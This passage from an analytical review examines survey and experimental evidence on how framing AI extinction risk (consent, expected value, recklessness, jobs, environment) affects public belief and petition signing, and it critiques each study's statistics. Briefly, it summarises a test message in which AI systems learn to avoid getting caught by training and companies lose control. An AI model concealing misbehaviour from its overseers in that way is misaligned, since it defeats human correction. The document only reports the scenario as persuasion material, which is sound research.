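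The second reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated multiplication. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could speed up sharply, and people who picture steady progress will think the danger is further away than it is. The team argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes such acceleration, therefore feel unrealistic to the public. The bias might well make people doubt a forecast about the next few years, but it is less relevant to a message that says AI could kill everyone and gives no date.

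The third reason is that people engage more with information that relates to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and films that depict one make it seem like fantasy. Trippenbach and colleagues consider a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion by showing a nuclear war that had never happened. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many millions of people remembered the Second World War.

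This explanation fits the ranking best, since most people have a job or know a child. But inequality and mental health are also familiar from daily life, and both did poorly.

A simpler explanation is that many respondents did not believe AI would cause extinction. The team itself cites surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. A person who thinks extinction won't happen can prefer a message about jobs without repressing any fear of death. The difference matters to campaigners because a gentler message may help if people are avoiding a frightening thought, but people who think the claim is false need evidence for it.

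Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their use of these theories is "inferential". They have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three effects occurs when people hear about AI, and they call for controlled studies to test them. They also cite Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low apart from a peak around the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, while news of the teenagers' deaths produced far more searches for "AI suicide". They call this evidence illustrative and limited, which is reasonable because people often search for a news story to get the details.

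If the self-reference explanation is right, consent messages should do better than expected-value messages. A consent message presents the listener as one of the people nobody asked, while an expected-value message focuses on billions of strangers and sometimes on future generations, who are even more remote from the listener. This prediction is a guess based on an untested explanation, but an experiment could prove it wrong.

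### Whether to lead with extinction at all

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with harms people already recognise. They hope that public anger about chatbots and children, for example, will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They also hope governments can later use the same rules against catastrophic risks. They compare this with the environmental movement, which joined separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy into one lasting political cause.

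*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, makes a similar case with newer evidence. It cites a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. Extinction did poorly in both the British and American results, but they differ on what should replace it. Jobs led in the Seismic test, which had no environmental theme.

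Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had described a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern and very little participation. The LessWrong post illustrates this gap by comparing a protest with a petition. About 300 people came to the campaign group PauseAI's largest ever protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The two are not closely comparable, because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march, and people living near a proposed data centre have a particular building to stop. The post also acknowledges that these residents are protesting about water, noise and electricity bills, not AI in the abstract.

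The post also reports that Seismic found concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60%. Advocates would need to check that the questions match before relying on either trend.

People who favour direct warnings can accept the MaxDiff ranking and still reject the advice, because the least compelling of six themes may change minds when someone explains it properly. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience members had chosen to attend, so they were hardly typical. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study with 100 participants, short explainers raised both concern about AI risks and support for regulation.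 Both studies measured belief or support, but Trippenbach and colleagues care more about whether people put pressure on politicians.

A second argument for directness is that campaigning on present-day harms may produce the wrong laws. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence. A campaign about job losses might win retraining schemes, and one about children might win age limits on chatbots. A company could comply with both and still build superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues accept much of this objection, warning that their approach could stall at symbolic measures or provoke the industry into dismissing AI risk as a moral panic. They think campaigners can avoid this by presenting each harm as a sign that AI needs broader rules. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls the overlap between the two sets of rules the least proven part of its argument.

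The disagreement is partly about audience. According to the same post, ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used arguments about catastrophic risk to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A legislator can listen to a long argument and act on it directly, whereas a voter usually sees a message for only a few seconds. Trippenbach and colleagues want mass support because they expect the technology lobby to win without it. A campaigner who thinks a few hundred legislators are enough has much less reason to care which of 18 messages the public prefers.

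Campaigners can talk about both extinction and other AI concerns. The post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* suggests keeping catastrophe as the subject but starting from shared values and speaking plainly and personally. That would address the self-reference problem without turning the conversation to jobs.

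The ranking may also have changed since October 2025. Polls have recorded more worry about AI since then, and Social Change Lab's researchers noticed that a scandal can shift attention quickly. Far more of their participants wrote about child safety in their open-ended answers during the week when outrage peaked over the chatbot Grok producing fake nude images.

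## Before-and-after studies of arguments and probability estimates

Extinction came last in the Seismic ranking, but participants in that test did not estimate how likely extinction was before and after reading a message. In several smaller studies, people did give both estimates, usually a few minutes apart, with a news article, a short argument or a talk in between. Average estimates rose in nearly all of these studies, by about 1 to 11 percentage points. None of the researchers set out to test a consent, fairness or expected-value message, but their results suggest what can happen when a message quotes a probability, which an expected-value message has to do.

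### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, ran the oldest of these studies. In December 2022 its researcher Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50, and each person read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. According to *Paper summary*, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. After the article or video, 40% added AI to the list or moved it higher.

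The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven news items, again with 50 people for each. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports the results, including answers to a new question that measured concern on a scale from 0 to 10. A Time magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate of extinction by 11 points, and another Time article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4, but each raised concern by 1.3 points. With only 50 readers per article, the gap between 11 and 4 could be partly luck. Still, the results suggest that a message can raise people's probability estimates much more than their concern.

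The Observatory noticed that items from outlets its participants trusted, such as The Economist and CNN, tended to raise concern more than items from Fox News. The items also differed in content, so the study can't separate the effect of the outlet from the effect of what it published.

Neither study had a comparison group, and some people would have given a different number the second time anyway.

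### Ten arguments and one about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and Nathan Young for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They surveyed about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. One of the arguments was a control. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

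In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. AI Impacts gives the average increase for the real arguments as "about 1.3%", without saying whether this means percentage points. It probably does, which would raise an average estimate from 24% to 25.3%. If it means a proportional increase, the average would have risen by about 0.3 points.

The table groups the arguments by how they changed people's estimates, with the claims as they appear in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*.

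| Effect on estimates | Argument | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Human non-alignment | With much more power, some people may choose futures that others would find catastrophic |
| Strongest | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands |
| Strongest | Speed | Events may move too fast for people to control them |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will dominate humans in the same way |
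| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals that are bad for people |
| Middle | Inferiority | People will hand most decisions to better decision-makers and lose control |
| Weak | Black boxes | Nobody understands how these powerful systems work inside |
| Weak | Large impacts | Anything that changes the world this much carries large risks |
| Weak | Multi-agent dynamics | Competition can produce results that none of the competitors want |
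| Weak | Music (control) | AI may contribute a lot to music production |
| Weakest | Expert opinion | Experts give a substantial chance, such as 5%, to extinction or disempowerment |

The arguments at the top are about ordinary human activity getting out of control, while those in the middle are about AI as a dangerous new kind of agent. Human non-alignment partly resembles a consent complaint, since it is about some people imposing a future that others would reject, but it contains no accusation against a company and no mention of permission. Multi-agent dynamics, which did poorly, resembles a recklessness message with nobody to blame.

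The samples behind this table are too small to justify choosing a campaign slogan from it. With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one. If 20% of them raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, about nine people moved up and seven moved down. If the argument had no effect and each of those 16 people was equally likely to move up or down, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 80% of the time.

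Even the result for the whole round is uncertain. About 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 15. AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy" and says it did no careful error checking.

The music argument ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates. An irrelevant argument should rank low, but this one would land in the bottom three 27% of the time even if all eleven were equally ineffective. It also ranked third from the top for how compelling people found it. People may have thought it was a good argument about music. All eleven arguments had average ratings between 2 and 3, so even a high rank did not mean people found an argument very compelling.

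One participant in the AI Impacts survey rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their risk estimate from 26% to zero. They wrote that most people expected AI to turn out well. A high rating may therefore not show that an argument raised someone's estimate, which is a problem for any message test that relies on the word "compelling", including the Seismic one.

### Quoting a 5% risk

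The argument from expert surveys came last, which surprised AI Impacts because advocates often point to such surveys. A reader who commented on its post suggested this happened because people who had started with a higher estimate moved towards the 5% mentioned in the argument. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen.

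A simple version of the idea is a weighted average, where w is the weight a reader gives to the quoted figure:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × 5%

If w is 0.2, someone who starts at 30% falls to 25%, while someone who starts at 1% rises to 1.8%. The survey average was 24%, which would fall by 3.8 points. The median was 11%, so more than half of participants started above 5% and could move down towards it.

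The explanation fits the result, but nobody has shown that it is right. If it is, the expert argument should raise the estimates of people who started below 5%. A fall in high estimates would not be enough evidence, because people who give an unusually high number once tend to give a lower one the next time, whatever they read in between. Their estimates need to be compared with those of people who started at the same level and read about music. AI Impacts has made its data public, but 45 readers are too few for a convincing answer once they are divided by starting point.

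The exact wording also matters, and it is uncertain. The 5% appears in one version of the argument, but AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a range of 0.4% to 5%, which would lower estimates further.

A person who guesses 30% and then learns that specialists say 5% has a decent reason to lower their estimate. To find out whether people are learning from the experts or only anchoring on the number, a researcher could show some of them the same number without attributing it to experts.

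In the weighted-average model, quoting a larger number than the familiar 5% would raise an audience's average estimate only if the number were above that average. The 5% is a median from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which asked AI experts three differently worded questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The mean for the most general wording was 16.2%. Quoting that figure would still lower an average of 24%, as would quoting the figure of just over 10% from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

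An expected-value message could succeed even if it lowers readers' probability estimates. It could tell people that a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and that no company should take such a gamble. A reader might then lower their estimate from 30% to 20% but decide, for the first time, that AI development should stop. AI Impacts measured estimates and ratings but did not ask about policy, so its survey doesn't show whether this happens.

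*Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study by Noah Wilson, gives weak evidence that a probability estimate might raise concern about AI. Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts. The text on expert opinion, printed in his appendix, reported that most AI researchers in a large survey gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or another catastrophe. Of its 25 readers, 80% said they had become more concerned and none said they had become less concerned. But the text also mentioned an open letter calling for a pause and a researcher who ranks AI above nuclear war as a threat to human survival, so the percentage may have contributed little to the increase.

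An advocate can also quote an expert's warning that contains no number, which avoids giving people a low figure to move towards. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better safeguards, and that "most people could die". Warnings by company leaders, which researchers have tried out in discussion groups, also avoid giving a low figure, and they have the further advantage that the speaker seems to be admitting something against their own interest.

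### The form of the answer

People's estimates also depend on how they enter them. AI Impacts gave some participants a text box, some a slider and some buttons marked with ranges. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Young suspected that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem more acceptable.

The slider produced more changes in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice without remembering the number. A study that uses a slider can therefore record a lot of movement unrelated to persuasion. With the buttons, real changes could go unrecorded. One button covered 5% to 25%, so a person could go from 6% to 24% without registering a change.

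The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey of college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2% when they answered in percentages. The institute later gave the same group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million. The institute both changed the format and added examples, so it isn't clear which had more influence.

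With 8 billion people alive, the first answer implies 160 million expected deaths and the second implies about 270. An expected-value message built on the public's own beliefs could start from either figure. This looks like a serious problem for the method, at least with ordinary audiences, because many people do not seem to have a fixed probability in mind that an advocate could multiply.

### Arguments with objections attached

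In its first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument. One objection to the large-impacts argument was that small changes can also have large effects, so by the same reasoning "perhaps we should never leave the house." Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. The team removed the counterarguments in later rounds, and estimates rose overall.

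Three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 attempts. Despite the tiny sample, this is stronger evidence than anything in the ranking of the arguments. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not.

In most message tests, participants see an argument with no reply. Real campaigns have opponents, and an advertisement that works in a survey may do nothing, or backfire, once a technology company has answered it. Another reader of the AI Impacts post proposed following each counterargument with a response to see whether the original effect returned.

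At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, the audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70% after Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk and took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes. The talk was based on Soares's book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin raised several objections, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing, and Soares could answer each one. The audience, length and setting all differed from those of an online survey, so the result is only a hint that an objection does less damage when it is answered.

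### An audience that chose to come

Kestin and Soares reported the Harvard results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so the speaker whose persuasiveness was being tested helped write the study. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. The analysis covers the 89 who did both. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the published rise is too large.

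The jump in the median exaggerates the change in another way. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so 40–60% became 50% and 60–80% became 70%. Someone whose belief moved from 59% to 61% would appear to have gained 20 points. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

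These starting estimates were very high. The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the numbers, but self-selection must also have contributed. People who go to an evening talk on why AI may kill everyone are more likely than most to think it might. Before Soares spoke, 93% of this audience agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. The share rose to 96% afterwards and could hardly have risen further.

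People who had heard least about the subject raised their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but this group is too small to show that experts became less worried.

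This pattern may be misleading because Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. A person who had just changed their mind might look back and decide they had known very little.

Other evidence also suggests that people with settled views are hard to move. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, forecasters who were worried about AI and others who were sceptical examined their disagreement at length. The groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe, and neither moved substantially towards the other.

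If newcomers are the easiest to persuade, the media studies from 2022 and 2023 may overstate the effect the same articles would have today. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks the share of Americans who name AI without prompting when asked for three possible causes of extinction. That share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey in 2026. The Observatory trusts the upward trend but puts little weight on the 34% itself, because its method is rough and some people answer carelessly or contradict themselves.

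Online samples have a milder form of the self-selection problem. The Observatory and Wilson both recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. A commenter on *Paper summary* warned that Prolific's unweighted participants are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A message that persuades them might be less persuasive to the country as a whole.

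### Asking people whether they changed

In Wilson's pilot, 79% of participants said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about as many said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Participants spent an average of about three minutes on the pilot, including answering the questions and entering payment details.

Wilson asked participants whether the reading had affected their concern, but not how concerned they were beforehand. He offered one answer for "less concerned", one for "no change" and three for different degrees of "more concerned". A participant who felt nothing but wanted to be helpful could easily have chosen "slightly more concerned", the answer 27% gave. A demand effect is most likely with this kind of question, because the answer the researcher hopes for is almost obvious. Of the 100 participants, 20 were Wilson's friends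 and family, whom he thanked for putting up with months of talk about AI risk.

Demand effects may be smaller than critics fear. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI system that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. One group was told openly that the AI would try to persuade them. Belief in the theories still fell by 9.1 points on average, and the warning made no detectable difference. This is reassuring but not decisive, because participants who were not warned may have guessed the aim anyway. The experiment also measured belief before and after the conversation, so participants could not simply claim to have changed their minds, as they could in Wilson's survey.

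In the same experiment, the effect was much weaker when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. If the same holds for extinction warnings, a bare accusation or probability might be less persuasive than an explanation of how the disaster would happen.

Wilson's best-scoring text was an explanation of that kind. In it, companies under market pressure keep expanding AI's role in business, government and the military, while training removes visible misbehaviour and the systems learn not to get caught. It averaged 1.88 on a scale where −1 meant less concerned and 3 meant much more concerned. The lowest-scoring text, about AI systems that interpret their goals too literally, averaged 1.24. The best-scoring text has much in common with a recklessness message, because the companies in it keep going despite repeated warnings.

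Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so this comparison is more reliable than his headline figure of 79%. All readers answered the same leading question, so a general wish to please him would have raised all four scores and could not by itself explain why one was higher. But with only 25 people per text, differences as large as those he found would arise by chance about 18% of the time even if all four texts worked equally well.

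## Randomised experiments on how AI risk is framed

Wilson's pilot was tiny, but other researchers have tested messages about AI in randomised experiments with thousands of people. None of these experiments gave every participant the same extinction warning and changed only the moral complaint, though some varied one element of the competing messages, such as the number of victims or a line about who holds power.

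### One victim or many

An expected-value message relies on people caring more when more lives are at stake. But people often respond more strongly to one person in need than to many, a finding psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. To see whether it applies to AI, researchers wrote short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers gave each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one story, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after they read it.

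Concern rose whichever story people read, but it rose slightly more after stories about individuals than after statistical ones (b = −0.06, p = 0.016). The regression coefficient b is the average difference in concern between the two groups of readers, and it is negative because the statistical version produced less concern.

This difference is very small. If b is in points on the concern scale, it is equivalent to one reader in 17 going up by one extra point and the other 16 answering as before. The p-value means that if both versions worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16 times in 1,000. Calculating back from the p-value gives a likely range of 0.01 to 0.11 for the true difference. An experiment with almost 1,800 participants can detect effects too small for a campaign to notice.

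Readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and the researchers attributed about two-thirds of the difference to vividness. That part of the result is weaker because the experiment did not randomise vividness. Readers might have called a story vivid because it had already alarmed them.

The most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only story set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. Trippenbach and colleagues had suggested that messages about extinction do badly because nobody has lived through anything like it. This result suggests that an invented disaster can still affect people when the story is about a particular victim, although nerve agents are a familiar kind of weapon.

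This is indirect evidence about expected-value messages, which multiply the probability of extinction (p) by the number of lives lost (N). A story about the number of victims gives only N, and readers do not have to multiply anything or count future generations. The victims in the story are also other people, whereas extinction would kill the reader too. Separate experiments test whether people think the loss of all 8 billion lives is worse than the number alone suggests.

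The result gives little support to consent messages either. They describe the reader as one of billions of people nobody asked, which is personal but is not a story about a named victim. A campaigner can fairly conclude that a story works better than a large number, but could use a story to support either argument.

### Fairness, power and permission

The closest thing to a test of the moral complaints is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social problems. The project had 8,255 participants, of whom 7,867 took part in three survey experiments. The institute ran these surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, so they began before ChatGPT existed and ended before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction.

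The messages were about bias in AI, such as police software that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods because it was trained on records of past over-policing. Each participant either read one short message, shown for at least 30 seconds, or went straight to the questions. Several messages contained complaints that also appear in warnings about extinction.

| Message | Main claim | Nearest framing |
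|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Private interests come before the public's, so AI can keep opportunities from some people | Fairness |
| Justice | AI does disproportionate harm to communities that have already suffered discrimination | Fairness |
| Rigged system | The rich and powerful control AI and use it to stay on top | Fairness |
| Critique of status quo | Companies face few rules and can use "irresponsible programming practices" | Recklessness |
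| Data autonomy | People's data are used "often without our full knowledge, understanding, or consent" | Consent |

None of the messages gives a probability, so the project has nothing to offer on expected value.

FrameWorks Institute recommends the justice message. It reports that in its survey experiments, this message helped people see how biased AI harms communities of colour and people on low incomes. The institute publishes no effect size for it, or for the fairness message and a similar one about rights. Effect sizes would have been useful because the three texts are unusually well matched. Each opens with a belief that "we" share as a society, followed by an objection that private interests come first, and ends with a demand for corporate accountability.

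The justice message states that AI is harming Black, Brown and low-income communities, and one of the survey's outcomes was agreement that biased AI harms racial and ethnic minorities. Even a large effect on that outcome would be hard to interpret, because some people may have agreed because they had just read the claim. The survey also asked about policies, including a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm, audits, and a halt to AI development until an independent assessment, but the institute bases its case for the justice message on people's understanding of harm, not on their support for any of these policies.

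The institute gives numbers for some of its metaphors, including two that are relevant to complaints about power. Both messages said that AI "echoes" what is in its data. In the first, AI echoed society's biases, and in the second, it echoed the interests of the powerful, who "have lots of control" while "the rest of us have very little". Compared with reading nothing, the first message raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75%, which was not statistically significant. The second raised it by a statistically significant 6.5%.

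So a line about power may have made the explanation more effective. That would be mildly encouraging for both fairness and consent messages, since the line is about who benefits and who decides. But the institute compared each version with the group that read nothing, not with the other version. The fact that one result was significant and the other was not does not prove that the two versions differ. The institute also tried adding a mention of power to a second metaphor, in which AI "amplifies" bias, but gives no separate figure for that version. The evidence that mentioning power helps would be much stronger if both metaphors had improved by a similar amount.

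The two data autonomy messages are the only ones that use the word "consent", and neither became a recommendation. This is weak evidence against appealing to consent, because only about 225 people read each message in that round, if the groups were equal. For the amplification metaphor, a change of 3.99% was significant and one of 3.57% was not, so a consent message could have had an effect of 2% or 3% that the test didn't detect.

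Consent to the use of data also differs from consent to a risk of extinction. A person can refuse to let a company train on their photographs while their neighbour agrees, but nobody can individually opt out of extinction, which is why Hansson's veto problem arises only for extinction risk. The data autonomy messages could therefore offer guaranteed rights over personal data as a practical remedy, and an extinction message has no equivalent.

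Picking a winner from a project of this kind is also difficult because a message can seem to work by chance. In its second survey, the institute compared 12 messages with the control group on five sets of questions, making 60 comparisons. If none of the messages had any effect, about three of those comparisons would still pass the usual 5% threshold for significance.

An experiment may find that a message has no detectable effect simply because a few minutes of reading is too little to change anyone's views. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment with a check for this. Four groups read packets about AI systems, some written as though the systems were people and some not. A fifth group, labelled "Doomsday", read articles about severe, large-scale risks to society. All five groups answered questions about AI before and after reading.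 If even the Doomsday articles didn't change readers' answers, finding no effect of wording would be only weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

The Doomsday articles would be a poor test of extinction framing because they differ from the other packets in subject, severity and content at once. An experiment on consent and expected value could still borrow the idea by having one group read something strong enough to move opinion and another read about an unrelated subject. A group that reads nothing, like the one FrameWorks used, is a weak comparison because any message might change people's answers just by making them think about AI.

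Some advocates now try out messages on computer models instead of the public. Safe to Say tests each message on 17 models of audiences such as policymakers' staff and journalists, and simulates how a claim changes as people retell it. In one simulation, a complaint about AI companies spending $175 million on elections became a vague wish to ban political donations by the third retelling. The service describes itself as a screening tool rather than a poll or focus group. Its simulations may catch a confusing sentence, but they cannot measure a treatment effect, because they only predict how people would respond.

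The same service warns that a single word can lower support by 9 to 20 percentage points, and it prefers "safety standards" to "regulation". The figure comes from climate messages tested on more than 60,000 people in 23 countries, so it may not apply to AI. If it does, what advocates call a policy could matter more than the moral argument that precedes it.

### Belief and policy support

Most of the FrameWorks results are about beliefs. An experiment on AI's environmental effects measured both beliefs and policy support, and the messages changed them by very different amounts. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to one of four messages or to none. Two positive messages said that AI saves energy and speeds up the shift away from fossil fuels. The other two, which were negative, compared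 AI's energy use with that of whole countries. One message of each kind came from a scientist and the other from a journalist.

Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. These are the average differences from the group that read nothing:

| Outcome | Positive messages | Negative messages |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
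| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 | −9.3 |

The negative messages changed beliefs more than five times as much as they changed support for regulation. Even the 5.4-point estimate is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.027. The result would just miss significance on an ordinary two-sided test, and the 95% interval runs from about zero to 11 points.

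In some studies, people raised their estimates of extinction risk after an article or a talk. But a large shift in belief can come with a small shift in policy support, perhaps because people have several reasons for their view of a policy and the message addresses only one. Someone who learns that data centres use a lot of electricity may still worry that regulation would eliminate jobs. Similarly, a message could double someone's estimate of extinction risk but leave their view of a pause almost unchanged.

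Support for the subsidy rose by 15.4 points, much more than support for regulation moved in either direction. The positive messages were about saving energy in buildings, and the subsidy was for heating and cooling them. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this overlap may explain the stronger effect, since the negative messages were about AI in general.

The choice of policy could distort a comparison of consent with expected value in the same way. If researchers asked whether the public should vote on superintelligence, the consent message would have an advantage, because it is nearly a request for such a vote. If they asked about spending more on safety research, the expected-value message might have the advantage, because the research would lower the probability of extinction. Support for a pause is a fairer outcome to measure, because both arguments can lead to it.

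Brodeur's team found that it made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Responses differed by messenger on only one of the many outcomes measured, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and with so many comparisons this difference could easily be due to chance. Because the team kept the content the same for both messengers, this is better evidence about the messenger's effect than the Existential Risk Observatory's comparison of news outlets.

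But it covers only two rather similar messengers. The journalist was reporting on scientists' findings, so both versions had scientific authority behind them. Jacob Coxon had a different kind of authority when he accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. An experiment could attribute his words to a former employee, an activist or nobody. Of the four messages, one about recklessness seems the most likely to vary in effect depending on who delivers it.

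### From concern to action

Environmental damage also came first in Social Change Lab's British trial, where extinction scored 14 on the index of willingness to act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, the lab planned to show groups messages about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, then measure whether people intended to act and whether they did something tangible, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. The lab varied the subject of the message but not the moral complaint, so the trial provides direct evidence about extinction as a topic but little evidence about consent or expected value.

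*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the lab registered its plans before the trial and that more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a promise to sign, though signing takes only seconds and commits the signer to very little.

The index ranks the harms but doesn't give the size of their effects. As an invented example, suppose it measured the increase in signatures over a group that read nothing. If 24% of that group signed and 34% signed after reading about the environment, the environmental message would have added 10 percentage points, and a score of 14 would mean the extinction message added 1.4. If the environmental message had added only 2 points, the ranking would be the same, but the extinction message would have added about 0.3 points, and the difference between the two would matter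 little to a campaign.

Chance also matters more here than you would expect from a total of 3,467 people. The proposal planned eight groups. If the lab kept to that number, each had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, the 95% margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be about 6 percentage points. The gap between 100 and 14 may well be larger than chance would produce, but a gap like the one between job losses (58) and damage to relationships (38) is much less reliable.

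In Seismic's surveys, people worried most about AI replacing human relationships, followed by job loss. In the British trial, messages about job losses did better than those about relationships, and both did much worse than messages about the environment. Safe to Say describes this gap between what worries people and what they will act on as the trial's "critical finding". The comparison is loose because Seismic surveyed five countries and used different questions, but it suggests that choosing a campaign theme from a poll about worries is risky.

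Two unrelated experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, support the same conclusion. Researchers had AI models talk to people and try to change their attitudes or get them to do something, such as sign a real petition or give money to charity. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. If that also holds for written warnings about AI, there is no particular reason to expect the message that raises concern the most to also get the most signatures.

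The environmental experiment showed a smaller gap of the same kind. People who read the negative messages said they would use AI less, by 9.3 points. But when Brodeur and colleagues asked them to choose between an AI-enabled thermostat and an ordinary one, they were no more likely than other participants to choose the ordinary one. The messages also did not make them significantly less willing to pay for a chatbot subscription.

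According to the account of the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were also more likely to act on harms that were happening now or that affected others they felt responsible for. The finding on anger seems to favour messages that accuse someone. A recklessness message blames companies for carelessness, and a consent message blames them for deciding on everyone's behalf, whereas a calculation of expected deaths may not blame anyone.

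This is a reasonable prediction but not a finding. The lab could randomly assign the messages people read but not how angry they felt. People who are quick to anger at technology companies may also be quick to sign petitions about them, whatever they have just read. To test the idea, researchers would need to compare two extinction messages, one with an accusation and one without, and measure both anger and signatures.

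The post's author advises against opening with extinction, then objects that corporations and investors are shaping the rules for everyone else without consent. "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room", he writes. He makes this objection about AI as a whole, but someone who agreed with his reading of the trial could also make it about extinction.

### Whether extinction crowds out other concerns

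Critics of extinction warnings worry that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI is already doing. The main evidence against this comes from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, concern about immediate harms did not fall. This removes one of the more serious objections to advocates mentioning extinction at all.

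Evidence that extinction stories leave concern about present-day harms intact does less to answer the objection about priorities. A person can be very concerned about both extinction and biased hiring software, but only one issue can be at the top of a voter's list, and a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for everything else. Extinction stories could therefore push present-day harms down the list without making people less concerned about them.

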